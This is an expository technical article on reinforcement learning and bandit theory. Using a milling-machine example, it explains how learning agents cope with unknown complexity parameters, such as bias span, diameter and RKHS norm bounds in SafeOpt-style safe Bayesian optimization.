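A workshop could run ten learners that assume 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 features, each for 50,000 parts. It could then cut another 50,000 parts with each learner's recommended setting and keep the setting with the best average. If 4 features matter, the recommendation of the learner that assumes 4 is within about √(4/50,000), or 0.009, of the best possible, and comparing the ten averages adds an error of about 0.004. An agent that knew 4 features mattered and used all million parts could get within 0.002. Most of the difference comes from splitting the parts among ten learners.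 The number of learners grows only with the logarithm of the largest number of features considered.

The same plan has very high ordinary regret. If the other nine recommendations are each 0.1 points below the best, the comparison phase alone loses 45,000 points. The plan is also useless if a single trial can wreck the spindle, since that damage counts whatever the goal is.

### Enough batches when the margin is unknown

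An agent can perform as well without knowing some parameters in advance, because it can respond to them as it learns. One is the margin parameter α, which describes how often two actions are nearly tied. The chance that their average rewards differ by less than δ, without being equal, is at most proportional to δ^α. A higher α means fewer near-ties and an easier problem.

Suppose the operator compares two speeds for blanks of varying hardness. In each band of hardness, the operator tries both speeds until one is clearly better. Near-ties take longer to resolve than clear cases, so the amount of testing adjusts to α. When each score arrives immediately, an algorithm of this kind achieves the best possible rate without being given α, provided that it is given the smoothness.

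Jiang and Ma (2025), in *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits*, study the case where scores arrive in batches, for instance because an outside laboratory inspects the parts. The operator must decide how many parts to cut before seeing their scores, and the best number depends on α. The operator wastes parts if the batch is too large, because the first few would have been enough to choose a speed, and has to commit to a speed with too little data if the batch is too small.

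With one feature, a smoothness exponent of 1 and two batches, their formula gives a cost of adaptation of T^0.24, which multiplies regret by about 28 for a million parts, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best compromise is a first batch of about 28 parts. That is many more than necessary if one speed is clearly better for every blank, but far too few if near-ties are common, in which case regret is about 110,000 instead of 4,000.

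A third batch reduces the factor from 28 to about 4. The penalty nearly disappears once the number of batches is on the order of log log T, which is under 3 for a million parts and under 4 for a trillion. A few chances to adjust are therefore nearly as good as continuous feedback, although the constant multiplying log log T may be large.

### Two unknowns that are free only separately

An agent that can learn either of two parameters with little loss of reward may still be unable to do without prior knowledge of both. Li's *Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits* (September 2026) gives an example. The options in this problem improve with use, as when operators get better at a new machining method through practice, but each improvement is no larger than the one before. Regret that grows more slowly than T is impossible here, so Li divides the best single option's total reward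 by the algorithm's expected total, and a lower ratio is better.

The first unknown is the scale, the reward that the best option reaches by the end of the run. The second is the curvature β, between 0 and 1, where a lower value guarantees that the reward rises faster early on. If the algorithm knows both and the run is long enough, the best ratio for k options is of order k^(β/(1+β)). For 100 options, that expression is 10 when β = 1 and about 4.6 when β = 1/2.

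Without noise, an algorithm can match this ratio to within a constant factor without knowing the scale, the curvature or the length of the run. Since an option's improvements never get larger, its latest improvement limits all later ones. Li's algorithm gives each option a random weight, repeatedly tries the option with the highest latest improvement relative to its weight, and then commits to one option.

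Noise hides these improvements. If each reward can be off by 10%, a rise from 100 to 101 is lost in an error of up to 10 points. The algorithm can still compare the rewards themselves, but it needs something to compare them with. Given the scale, it can drop options that fall too far behind. Given the curvature, it can work out how many options to sample and how long to try each one. Either one alone brings the ratio back to within a constant of the best.

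An algorithm with neither does worse by a factor that grows like √(ln k / ln ln k), where k is the number of options. Li's exact expression is about 1.7 for 100 options and 2.3 for a million, leaving out a constant that depends on the noise. The loss is small, but it shows that a designer can't check unknown parameters one at a time and assume the results combine.

### Whether the agent can check these conditions

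Variation in the features is the easiest condition to check, because the agent sees the features of every possible action before it chooses and can estimate γ without extra trials. ModCB already computes the necessary averages from all rounds. The agent can't use this estimate to detect features missing from its list or to check whether scores are really a weighted sum of the features. The estimate also doesn't protect the agent if later blanks differ from earlier ones.

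Some favourable conditions help even if the designer has not checked for them. Regret balancing drops a clearly wrong learner sooner than a slightly wrong one, whether or not the designer expected a large gap, and its worst-case bound still holds if the gap is small. Similarly, an agent that learns from every score as it arrives can benefit from a favourable margin without being told that one exists.

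Self-similarity is different because checking it can take as much exploration as the agent hoped to avoid. If a self-similar reward function gains one narrow bump that makes the other speed better for a few blanks, the condition fails, but the agent's data look the same until it has tried that speed often enough on blanks of that hardness. Ruling out every such bump takes the same extensive search that adaptation otherwise requires. The agent also can't confirm that rewards from improving options are free of noise. A drop in reward after further use would reveal noise, but noise can also produce a smoothly rising curve that looks genuine.

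## Reinforcement learning with an unknown diameter or bias span

If the milling machine's condition changes as it cuts, the operator can try a setting in a given condition only once the machine reaches that condition, which may take a long time. The regret then depends on two more unknowns, the diameter and the bias span. In a long enough run, an agent can do about as well without knowing them, but it can't always tell how well it is doing.

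### How far apart the two measures can be

Suppose the machine runs indefinitely and never resets. A policy's gain is its long-run average reward per round. Even if the gain is the same from every starting state, some states are better to start from than others, because it takes time to get from a bad state to a good one. The bias of a state is the difference between the total reward a policy collects from there and the total it would collect by earning the gain in every round. The bias span H is the difference between the highest and lowest bias under the optimal policy. The diameter D is the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart, using the fastest policy for that trip. With rewards between 0 and 1, H is never larger than D.

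Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, use a pair of problems that fits the workshop well. In its normal state, the machine scores 1/2 on every part. The operator can instead run a setup routine, which scores 0 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of putting the machine into a precise state, where a part scores 1. The machine comes in two versions:

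- **Fleeting.** The machine returns to normal after one precise part. The best policy never runs the routine. Being in the precise state is worth only half a point more than being in the normal one, so H is 1/2. Getting there takes 10,000 rounds on average, so D is 10,000.
- **Lasting.** The machine stays precise until the operator switches it back. The best policy runs the routine until it works and then scores 1 on every part. Starting in the normal state costs 10,000 points on average, so H and D are both 10,000.

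D can even be infinite while H is finite, for example if the machine can never return to its factory-new state. Guarantees that depend on H are therefore stronger than those that depend on D.

### What a wrong bound on the span does

Peter Auer, Thomas Jaksch and Ronald Ortner introduced UCRL2 in 2008. The algorithm keeps a confidence set of models and follows the policy that would be best under the most favourable one. Its regret after T steps is at most of order DS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, where D is the diameter, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The most favourable model can greatly overestimate the value of a state that the agent has hardly visited.

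Later algorithms limit this optimism using an upper bound c on H that the designer supplies. SCAL, from *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), clips its value estimates so that no state's estimate exceeds the lowest by more than c. Its regret bound grows in proportion to c instead of D.

If c is too high, SCAL's regret bound gets worse, although a small modification keeps it from exceeding the bound that D would give. If c is too low, SCAL has no regret bound and can settle on a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. If the designer sets c to 1 for the lasting machine, the agent values a successful setup at no more than 1 point. It therefore gives up on the routine once the chance of success looks lower than about 1/2, and loses half a point on every later part. With c at 10,000 on the fleeting machine, the agent would keep running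 the routine until it had seen the precise state, and would lose about 5,000 points.

### Finding a good policy with a simulator

An agent with a generative model can sample a next state from any state and action, as if it had a simulator. The usual task is to find a policy whose gain is within ε of the best from every starting state, using as few samples as possible. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, showed that about SAH/ε² samples are enough if the agent knows H. No algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

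Their method discounts future rewards, so that a reward one round later counts only γ times as much. The agent then looks ahead about 1/(1−γ) rounds. With n samples for each pair of state and action, the resulting policy's gain falls short of the best by at most about

(1−γ)H + √((H+1)/n) + 1/((1−γ)n).

The first term is large if the agent doesn't look far enough ahead to see delayed benefits. The last is large if it looks so far ahead that errors in its model build up. A designer who knows H can balance the two by setting 1/(1−γ) to about √(n(H+1)).

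An agent could instead estimate H from samples, but Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, proved that the number of samples this takes cannot be bounded in terms of S, A, H and the required accuracy alone. In their example, one policy has an average reward of 1/2 per step and is easy to start from any state. Another has an average reward of R but depends on a state that is very hard to reach. If R is just below 1/2, H is 1/2. If R is just above 1/2, the second policy is optimal and H is very large. To bound H, the agent must therefore find out which policy is better, which takes on the order of 100 million samples if their average rewards differ by 0.0001. An agent that only needs a policy within 0.01 of the best can use either one, so estimating H can be much harder than finding a good enough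 policy.

Tuynman and colleagues instead estimate D, which doesn't depend on the rewards and so doesn't jump when a different policy becomes optimal. Their algorithm finds an upper bound of at most 4D and uses it in place of H. It takes about SAD/ε² samples when ε is small. This is near the minimum possible if D and H are similar, but wasteful on the fleeting machine, where D is 20,000 times H.

Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, reached the rate based on H without knowing or estimating it:

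1. Draw n samples for each pair of state and action, and build a model from them.
2. Find the best policy in this model for a range of look-ahead lengths, from √n to n rounds, doubling each time.
3. For each length, compute a lower bound L on the true gain of that policy and an upper bound U on the best possible gain.
4. If the narrowest interval from L to U is at most ε wide, return its policy. Otherwise, double n and start again.

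The agent can compute both bounds because they use the span of its own estimated discounted values instead of H. It chooses a look-ahead length at which the data show that the errors are small, and this length is not an estimate of H. The agent therefore gets a certificate, a guarantee computed from its data that its policy is within ε of the best, without knowing H.

Another version of the algorithm can also take advantage of simple policies that are nearly optimal. Suppose parts cut in the lasting machine's precise state scored only 0.51. The best policy would then have a span of about 5,100, and with 10,000 samples per pair the usual guarantee would allow an error of about 0.7, ignoring constants and logarithms. A policy that never runs the setup routine loses only 0.01 per part and has a span of 1/2. This version is guaranteed to come within about 0.012 of that policy, and therefore within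 about 0.022 of the best one.

### Low regret in a single run

Most agents have no simulator and must continue from whatever state each action leaves them in. For this setting, *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gave the first computationally practical algorithm with regret of order √(HSAT), the best possible rate, without prior knowledge of H. The algorithm does assume that H is at most T^(1/5), which is true for any fixed H if the run is long enough. This limit is only about 16 for a run of a million parts, and the run would need at least 10^20 parts for the limit to reach the lasting machine's span of 10,000.

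Assuming too low a bound in short runs is acceptable here because the agent can lose at most 1 point per round. If the optimal rate applies only after some number of rounds, the agent loses at most that many points in a shorter run, and the designer can treat this as a start-up loss.

Zamir and colleagues developed a simpler algorithm, FOCUS, that reaches the optimal rate in fewer steps than Boone and Zhang's. It clips its estimates as SCAL does. If H is given, FOCUS has the optimal rate once T is at least HS³A. If H is unknown, FOCUS uses √(T/(S³A)) as the bound on H, and T must be at least H²S³A. For the lasting machine, with two states and two actions, these thresholds are 160,000 and 1.6 billion parts, ignoring logarithms. The threshold for Boone and Zhang's algorithm is about 10^58 parts.

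No algorithm can avoid the extra factor of H, as the two versions of the machine show. Suppose an agent has a million parts to cut and aims for a regret of about √T, or 1,000, on the fleeting machine. Each use of the setup routine loses half a point, so the agent can run the routine only about 2,000 times. With that many tries, it has an 82% chance of never reaching the precise state, and it can't tell the two machines apart until it gets there. If it gives up and the machine is the lasting one, it loses about 500,000 points. An agent that knew H was 10,000 would have kept running the routine and lost about 10,000 points, while one that knew H was 1/2 would never have run it.

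In general, an agent that keeps its regret on the fleeting machine to about √T can use the routine only about √T times, so it can't reliably find a precise state that takes much longer to reach. Its guarantee for lasting machines therefore can't start until T is about H². An agent with a generative model avoids this delay because it can directly sample what happens after a part is cut in the precise state.

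### A good policy from a single run

An agent can have low regret without having learned a good policy. Suppose it runs a machine that very rarely jams, and only one sequence of six actions, with ten choices at each step, will clear a jam. The agent may run the machine for years without a jam and have no regret. But a fixed policy with the wrong sequence eventually leaves the machine jammed for good, so the policy's long-run average reward is zero.

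Tuynman and colleagues use this kind of problem to prove that the number of rounds needed to find a good policy in a single run can't be bounded by any polynomial in S, A and H. An operator who knows the sequence can clear a jam in six steps, so H is at most 7, the number of states. But the agent has to see a jam before it can learn how to clear one. If jams are rare enough, learning this takes on the order of A^(S−1)/ε rounds, or 10 million for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, even if the agent knows H. The result doesn't rule out a bound that depends on D, because D is also enormous in this problem.

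An agent can't run a low-regret algorithm for long enough and keep the policy it ends up with, because one policy may be better for the first N rounds while another is better in the long run. N can be arbitrarily large, and an agent that doesn't know N can't tell when to stop trusting short-term results.

Their own algorithm for a single run, Online-DFE, estimates D and then collects the same number of samples for every pair of state and action. It needs about SAD²/ε² rounds for small ε, a factor of D more than with a generative model. They left open whether this extra factor was necessary. Wang (2026), in *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory*, published in October, showed that it isn't, with an algorithm that needs about

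SA(H+1)/ε² + SAD/ε

rounds, plus a start-up cost of at most about SAD². It does not need to know H or D.

Online-DFE wastes time by collecting equal numbers of samples from every state-action pair, since some states may take thousands of rounds to reach. Wang's algorithm first explores, favoring pairs it has seldom tried, and records how often it tries each one. It then collects fresh samples in those proportions, which it can do quickly in that environment. From these it computes bounds L and U on the gain, as the 2025 algorithm does, and stops if they are within ε of each other. Otherwise it repeats the process with more exploration, more samples or both.

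For ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the methods compare as follows on the two machines:

| Method | Access to states | Must know H | Fleeting machine | Lasting machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurek and Chen, 2024 | Generative model | Yes | 60,000 | 400 million |
| Tuynman and colleagues | Generative model | No | Over 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Zurek and Chen, 2025 | Generative model | No | 60,000 | 400 million |
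| Tuynman and colleagues, Online-DFE | Single run | No | 12 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Wang | Single run | No | 4 million | 400 million |

On the lasting machine, learning from a single run takes about as many samples as learning with a generative model. Wang proves that the worst-case rates match for a broad class of problems, such as those where each action leads to at most two possible next states and ε is at most 1/32. On the fleeting machine, the single run takes about 70 times as many rounds, because the agent has to reach the precise state to find out that it is not worth reaching.

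### Adapting without a certificate

These results are compatible because they concern different goals. An agent can achieve low regret without knowing H or how good its current policy is. An agent that must return a good policy and report when it has found one needs a certificate of that policy's quality, but it can produce one without bounding H. Only estimating H itself to a useful accuracy can take arbitrarily many samples when H is small.

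An agent can also adapt to an unknown complexity parameter without being able to certify the result. The simplest way to use a generative model is to take n samples for each pair of state and action, build a model from them and use that model's best policy. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, November 2026) proved that this policy's gain is within about √(D/n) of the best, ignoring logarithms. The method doesn't use D, and this is the best possible rate in terms of D for methods that fix the number of samples in advance. But a designer who doesn't know D can't use the guarantee to tell how good the policy is. With 10,000 samples per pair, the error bound is about 0.01 if D is 1 but about 1 if D is 10,000, and any policy meets a bound of 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1.

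More data doesn't always let an agent guarantee that it has found the best policy, either. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, consider two policies with the same long-run average reward, one of which also earns more at the start. That policy is better, but the other would be better if its average were even slightly higher. Their algorithm treats two policies as tied if their estimated averages differ by less than t^(−1/4) after t rounds, then chooses the one with the higher early reward. This tolerance shrinks more slowly than the error in the estimates, so the chance of recommending the wrong policy falls towards zero whether or not the tie is real. But no finite amount of data can rule out a difference too small to have shown up yet. If the tie is real, the agent's recommendation eventually becomes almost certain to be right, but the agent can never stop and guarantee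 that it is.

Boone and Tuynman prove that an agent can stop with a guarantee only if a single policy satisfies the standard optimality equations in every state. This restriction arises because they require the policy to be exactly optimal. If an ε-optimal policy is enough, two tied policies both qualify, and the agent does not have to determine whether one is better.

The difference between adapting and certifying matters much more for a safe agent, because the agent needs its guarantee before it acts. A low-regret algorithm can assume too low a bound on H for a short run because the possible loss is limited. But if the assumed bound determines which actions the agent treats as safe, a single mistake can break the spindle.

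Wang's certificate would not solve this problem. It covers the final policy's long-run average, not what happens during learning, and the agent gets it only after trying every action in every state. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage. Suppose the setup routine had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrecking the machine instead of making it precise. The operator would need to know this before running the routine, but could not learn it by cutting parts in the normal state.

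## Safe exploration with an assumed bound on complexity

If a speed might wreck the spindle, the operator has to judge its safety from trials at other speeds. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which makes this kind of inference in bandit problems and guarantees, with high probability, that every trial is safe. The designer must supply an upper bound B on the RKHS norm of the unknown function before the first trial, and the guarantee depends on this bound.

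### How SafeOpt extends its safe set

Let the safety margin at a speed be the gap between the vibration there and the level that damages the spindle. A speed is safe if its margin is at least 0, and the operator gets a noisy measurement of the margin with each part. In the original SafeOpt, the reward itself has to stay above a threshold. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended the algorithm to safety measures separate from the reward and used it to tune the flight controller of a quadrotor. On the milling machine, their version works as follows:

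1. Start with a safe set of one or more speeds that the operator already knows to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the trials so far. This gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the margin at every speed, tried or not.
3. For each speed, compute the confidence interval μ ± βσ.
4. Extend the safe set. Take the lower end of the interval at a speed already in the set, and subtract the largest drop that the assumed Lipschitz constant allows between that speed and a new one. If the result is at least 0, add the new speed.
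5. Within the safe set, find the speeds that might have the highest reward and those that might enlarge the set if their margins turned out to be at the top of their intervals. Try whichever of these has the widest interval, then return to step 2.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel determines how closely the margins at two speeds are correlated. Under the common squared exponential kernel, the correlation between speeds a distance r apart is exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. With a length scale of 200 revolutions per minute (rpm), the correlation is 0.97 for speeds 50 rpm apart and 0.14 for speeds 400 rpm apart. Suppose that before any trials, the margin at every speed has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If many trials at 1,000 rpm then establish a margin of 1 there, the estimate at 1,050 rpm is 0.97 with a standard deviation of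 0.25. At 1,400 rpm it is 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the margin there is almost as uncertain as before the trials.

The widest intervals usually lie at the edge of the safe set, so the agent begins by exploring outwards. It starts comparing rewards once the margins at the edge get close to 0. SafeOpt is guaranteed only to find a speed close to the best one it can reach safely. If resonance makes every speed between 1,300 and 1,500 rpm dangerous, an agent that starts at 1,000 stays below 1,300, even if 1,600 would be safe and better.

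### Where the assumed bound enters

A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is the set of functions that can be built by adding up bumps shaped like the kernel. If a function is a sum of bumps αᵢk(·, xᵢ), its squared norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j. Sharp changes need large bumps of opposite sign close together, which makes the norm large. With a length scale of 200 rpm, a function that equals 1 at both 1,000 and 1,050 rpm can have a norm as low as 1.01. A function that falls from 1 to −1 between those speeds has a norm of at least 8.1. If the same fall takes 400 rpm, a norm of 1.5 is enough.

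The norm limits how far the function can be from the estimate. Without noise, a function with norm at most B that passes through all the measurements is never more than B standard deviations from the mean. Noise requires a further allowance. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the multiplier that most analyses of SafeOpt use as

β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

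where R measures the size of the noise and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The information gain γ is the most that the trials so far could have revealed about the function. With R = 0.2, δ = 0.01 and γ about 7, the noise term is about 1.

Consider an untried speed with a mean margin of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, in the version of SafeOpt that adds a speed whenever the lower end of its own interval is at least 0:

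| Assumed bound B | β | Lower end of the interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 | Add to the safe set |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 − 3.5 × 0.3 = −0.05 | Leave out |

The data are the same in both rows, and so is the fitted model. Only the designer's assumption about complexity differs.

If B is at least the true norm, then with probability at least 1 − δ the intervals contain the function at every speed and after every trial. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that this holds even if an adversary chose the function. The guarantee does not cover functions whose norm exceeds B.

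Some recent methods use B both to compute the intervals and to limit how much the function can change between two settings. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) uses B for the second purpose in place of a separate Lipschitz constant. The limit is B times a distance computed from the kernel, and here that distance is about 0.25 for speeds 50 rpm apart. Between two such speeds, the margin can therefore change by at most about 0.25 if B = 1 and about 2.5 if B = 10. An error in B then affects both the intervals and what the agent infers about one speed from the next.

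### What happens when the bound is too low

Suppose the true margin is 1 at 1,000 rpm but −0.1 at 1,050, and the designer has set B to 1. With a noise term of 1, β is 2. After many trials at 1,000 rpm, the agent's interval for 1,050 runs from 0.48 to 1.46. The agent adds 1,050 to the safe set and may try it next, which would damage the spindle. Any function that fits both margins has a norm of at least 4.5, so the designer has underestimated the complexity. If B had been 4.5, the lower end of the interval would have been about −0.4, and the agent would not have tried 1,050.

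The agent would have reported 1,050 rpm as safe with 99% probability, because its trials at 1,000 rpm fit a nearly flat margin just as well as one that drops sharply. This is the two-world problem again, except that the trial that distinguishes the two worlds also causes the damage.

Later data don't necessarily correct the mistake either. The original SafeOpt keeps only the overlap between each new interval and all the earlier ones, so the lower ends never fall and no speed leaves the safe set. This is harmless if all the intervals are correct, and the proof of the guarantee relies on it. But if an early interval was wrong, the agent keeps treating the speed as safe even when a new estimate on its own would exclude it. Berkenkamp and colleagues also give a more practical version that doesn't require the intervals to shrink this way.

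### What happens when the bound is too high

Many robotics applications use a version of SafeOpt that relies only on the confidence intervals and needs no Lipschitz constant. In this version, overestimating B can stop exploration permanently. The standard deviation at 1,050 rpm never falls below 0.25, however often the operator repeats the trial at 1,000 rpm, because knowing the margin at one speed exactly still leaves the margin at the next uncertain. If the margin at the starting speed is 1, the lower end of the interval at 1,050 rpm is above 0 only if β is below about 3.9. An agent with B = 10 has a larger β, so on a dial that moves in steps of 50 rpm it never tries a second speed.

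With a correct Lipschitz constant, as in the original SafeOpt, more trials do help. Repeating a known safe speed narrows its interval, and eventually the agent can extend the safe set. But the interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so making the multiplier β ten times as large requires about a hundred times as many trials. Sui and colleagues' bound on the time needed to find a near-optimal safe speed also grows with the square of this multiplier. If a workshop has only 20 test parts, an agent that needs 2,000 trials to extend the safe set is no more useful than one that can never extend it.

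Even a correct B can produce intervals too wide to use if the noise term is too cautious. Sui and colleagues' original formula sets the multiplier to

√(2B + 300γ·log³(t/δ)),

where B bounds the square of the norm and t is the number of trials. For t = 10, γ = 7 and δ = 0.01, this is at least 830, whatever B is. Intervals of 830 standard deviations would rule out practically every untried speed.

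Engineers usually avoid the problem by ignoring the formula. Fiedler and colleagues list published applications that set β to 2, 3 or 4, and they knew of no earlier implementation that used a valid bound. The practice has continued. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, report that most practical applications still use a constant such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the guarantee. (Bayesian optimization is the general method of choosing expensive trials with the help of a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process.)

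A safe agent needs the intervals to hold at all speeds and after every trial, for whatever function its machine has. A multiplier of 2 does not guarantee this. A normally distributed quantity is within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time, but that figure applies to a single speed, and only if the function is a random draw from the assumed Gaussian process.

### Experiments with wrong bounds

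Fiedler and colleagues first tested how often intervals with β = 2 fail to contain the function. They generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of exactly 10 and drew 10,000 data sets for each, with 100 noisy measurements at random inputs per data set. They then fitted a Gaussian process to each data set, using the correct kernel and length scale. On average, the function fell outside the interval somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the failure rate must have varied widely between functions.

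An interval can miss the function without causing an unsafe trial, for example if it fails only where the function is far above the threshold. So they also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10. They set the threshold slightly below each function's average, which made a substantial part of the range unsafe. The agents had the correct kernel and a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope. Only β or B differed:

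| Setting | Runs with an unsafe trial, all functions | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, as in practice | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5, too low | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10, correct | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20, too high | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance measures how good the agent's preferred setting is at the end, on a scale where the safety threshold is 0% and the best possible setting is 100%.

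On the worst function, β = 2 led to unsafe trials in 2,862 of 10,000 runs (28.62%), and B = 2.5 did so in 1,338 (13.38%). The runs with an assumed B were allowed to fail with a probability of 1%, or in about 100 runs. The correct norm led to no unsafe trials. The published version of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* states that the researchers picked this function because it showed significant violations, so these failure rates are not typical. The choice is still fair because the guarantee is supposed to cover every function with a norm within the bound.

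Averaged over all 100 functions, the agents with B = 2.5 broke the constraint in fewer than 1% of runs, although the true norm was four times as high. On the worst function, however, the risk per run was about 13%. An engineer who tried this setting on a collection of simulated machines and looked only at the average would conclude that it met the 1% target, but a workshop whose only machine resembles the worst function would face the 13% risk.

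The correct bound also kept 30% of runs from starting, ten times as many as B = 2.5, and lowered final performance by about 6 percentage points. Doubling B to 20 added no safety that the experiment could detect and more than doubled the share of runs that didn't start. The correct bound led to no violations in a million runs, although the guarantee allowed about 10,000, so the intervals were evidently wider than these functions required. This gives designers a practical reason to choose a lower β, but the experiment doesn't show how much lower would be safe on a machine they haven't tested.

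A value of B that is correct for one kernel can be far too low for another, because the norm is defined relative to the kernel. With a length scale of 200 rpm, a fall from 1 to −1 over 50 rpm requires a norm of at least 8.1, but with a length scale of 800 rpm it requires at least 32. In another test, the agents used the true norm but assumed a length scale four times too long, which also underestimates complexity. They made unsafe trials in 12.57% of runs. Stenger and colleagues cite a case from practice in which a wrongly specified Gaussian process led to safety violations.

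### Why engineers rarely know the norm

Assuming that the norm is finite is usually harmless. Sui and colleagues note that on a dial with a finite number of settings, every function has a finite norm under many standard kernels. SafeOpt needs an actual number, though, and Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive one from realistic engineering knowledge except in trivial cases. They went through the known mathematical descriptions of the norm:

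- **From values at selected points.** These calculations can show that the norm is at least some number, as with the fall from 1 to −1 above, but a safe agent needs an upper bound. They also require exact values of the function, while the agent has only noisy ones.
- **From a weighted sum of components.** For many kernels, one can split the function into standard components and add up their squared sizes with suitable weights. An engineer who knew all the components would already know the function.
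- **From frequencies.** For kernels that depend only on the distance between settings, the norm is a kind of energy that gives much more weight to rapid variation than to slow variation. This explains what the norm measures, but engineers don't usually know the frequency content of a function they have yet to explore.

Knowing the function's range and steepest slope doesn't help much in bounding its norm, because tiny ripples can dominate the norm. Suppose the kernel is squared exponential with a length scale of 200 rpm, and the margin has a ripple that repeats every 200 rpm and fades out gradually towards the ends of a long dial. The ripple's norm is more than 10,000 times that of a slow change of the same height. A ripple of 0.001 can therefore have a larger norm than a slow change of 10, even though the ripple is far too small to matter to the spindle and hardly affects the slope.

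A method that fits a function to logged data can run without knowing the norm, and an engineer can adjust its settings until it predicts held-out data well. A safe agent can't be tuned this way because the safety constraint applies from the first trial. If the workshop adjusts β after each broken spindle until the breakages stop, it has already had the accidents that SafeOpt was supposed to prevent.

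Records from similar machines would help, if they exist. When Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on spinal cord stimulation in rats, they fitted the kernel to data from 351 earlier stimulations. Even with such records, the designer has to assume that the new machine or patient is no more complex than those on record.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that no one can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm. They propose LoSBO, which uses only a slope bound and a noise bound for safety. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, call the assumption of a known bound "highly unrealistic" and instead estimate the norm from data. The assumption is still in use. *Safe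 Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (December 2025) relaxes what the designer has to assume about the noise but still takes the norm as known.

SafeOpt with a constant β has nevertheless worked on quadrotors, walking robots and other hardware. Fiedler et al. and Stenger et al. both describe its behaviour as "cautious". That caution may be enough when a failed trial only wastes a test run. If a few crashes are acceptable, Fiedler et al. recommend algorithms designed to tolerate them, because these can explore more aggressively and may find better settings.

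## Replacing the assumed bound with an estimate or a weaker assumption

Engineers rarely know the norm bound that SafeOpt needs. An agent might instead estimate the bound from its own trials or rely on an assumption that is easier to check. No number of trials can provide an upper bound on its own, because the true function may change sharply between two tested speeds.

### What can hide between two trials

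Suppose the operator measures a safety margin of exactly 1 at both 1,000 and 1,100 rpm. With a squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 200 rpm, the simplest function through these two points has a norm of 1.03. Another function passes through the same points but dips to −0.1 at 1,050 rpm, which takes a norm of about 26. Both fit the data, so the measurements show that the norm is at least 1.03 but put no upper limit on it. A trial at 1,050 rpm would show whether the margin dips there, but it could wreck the spindle, and a narrower dip with an even larger norm could still lie between 1,000 and 1,050 rpm.

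The same is true of any finite set of trials, even without noise. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that the norm of the simplest function that fits the data is only a lower bound on the true norm. The designer has to assume that hidden dips are absent or unlikely.

### Enlarging the class during the run

In 2019, Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause proposed a method that starts with a simple class of functions and enlarges it. According to Tokmak and colleagues, it shortens the length scale and raises the norm bound over time, so that the class eventually contains the true function.

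This works for regret, where assuming too simple a class early on causes limited loss, but not for safety, because the agent assumes the simplest class when it has the least data. If the true norm is 4.5 and the agent starts with a bound of 1, it may break the spindle on its second trial, long before the bound reaches 4.5. The method also doesn't guarantee when the class will contain the true function. Fiedler and colleagues point out that such schemes may try unsafe settings.

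### Bounding the slope and the noise

LoSBO, the algorithm that Fiedler and colleagues propose, still uses a Gaussian process to choose the next trial, but not to decide which trials are safe. After measuring a margin y at speed x, it adds every speed x′ for which

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ 0,

where E is the largest possible measurement error and L the steepest possible slope. With a measured margin of 6 units at 1,000 rpm, an error of at most 1 and a slope of at most 2 units per 100 rpm, every speed within 250 rpm is safe. If both bounds are correct, this is certain, not just highly probable. The slope bound also rules out hidden dips. If the operator measures 6 units at both 1,000 and 1,100 rpm, the margin at 1,050 can't be below 4.

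The kernel, the length scale and the multiplier β no longer affect safety, so the operator can adjust them during the run to improve exploration. In the experiment on 100 functions with a norm of 10, LoSBO made no unsafe trials. It failed to start in 0.018% of runs, while SafeOpt, given the correct norm, failed to start in about 30%. LoSBO's final performance was 90.90%, about 8 percentage points higher than SafeOpt's.

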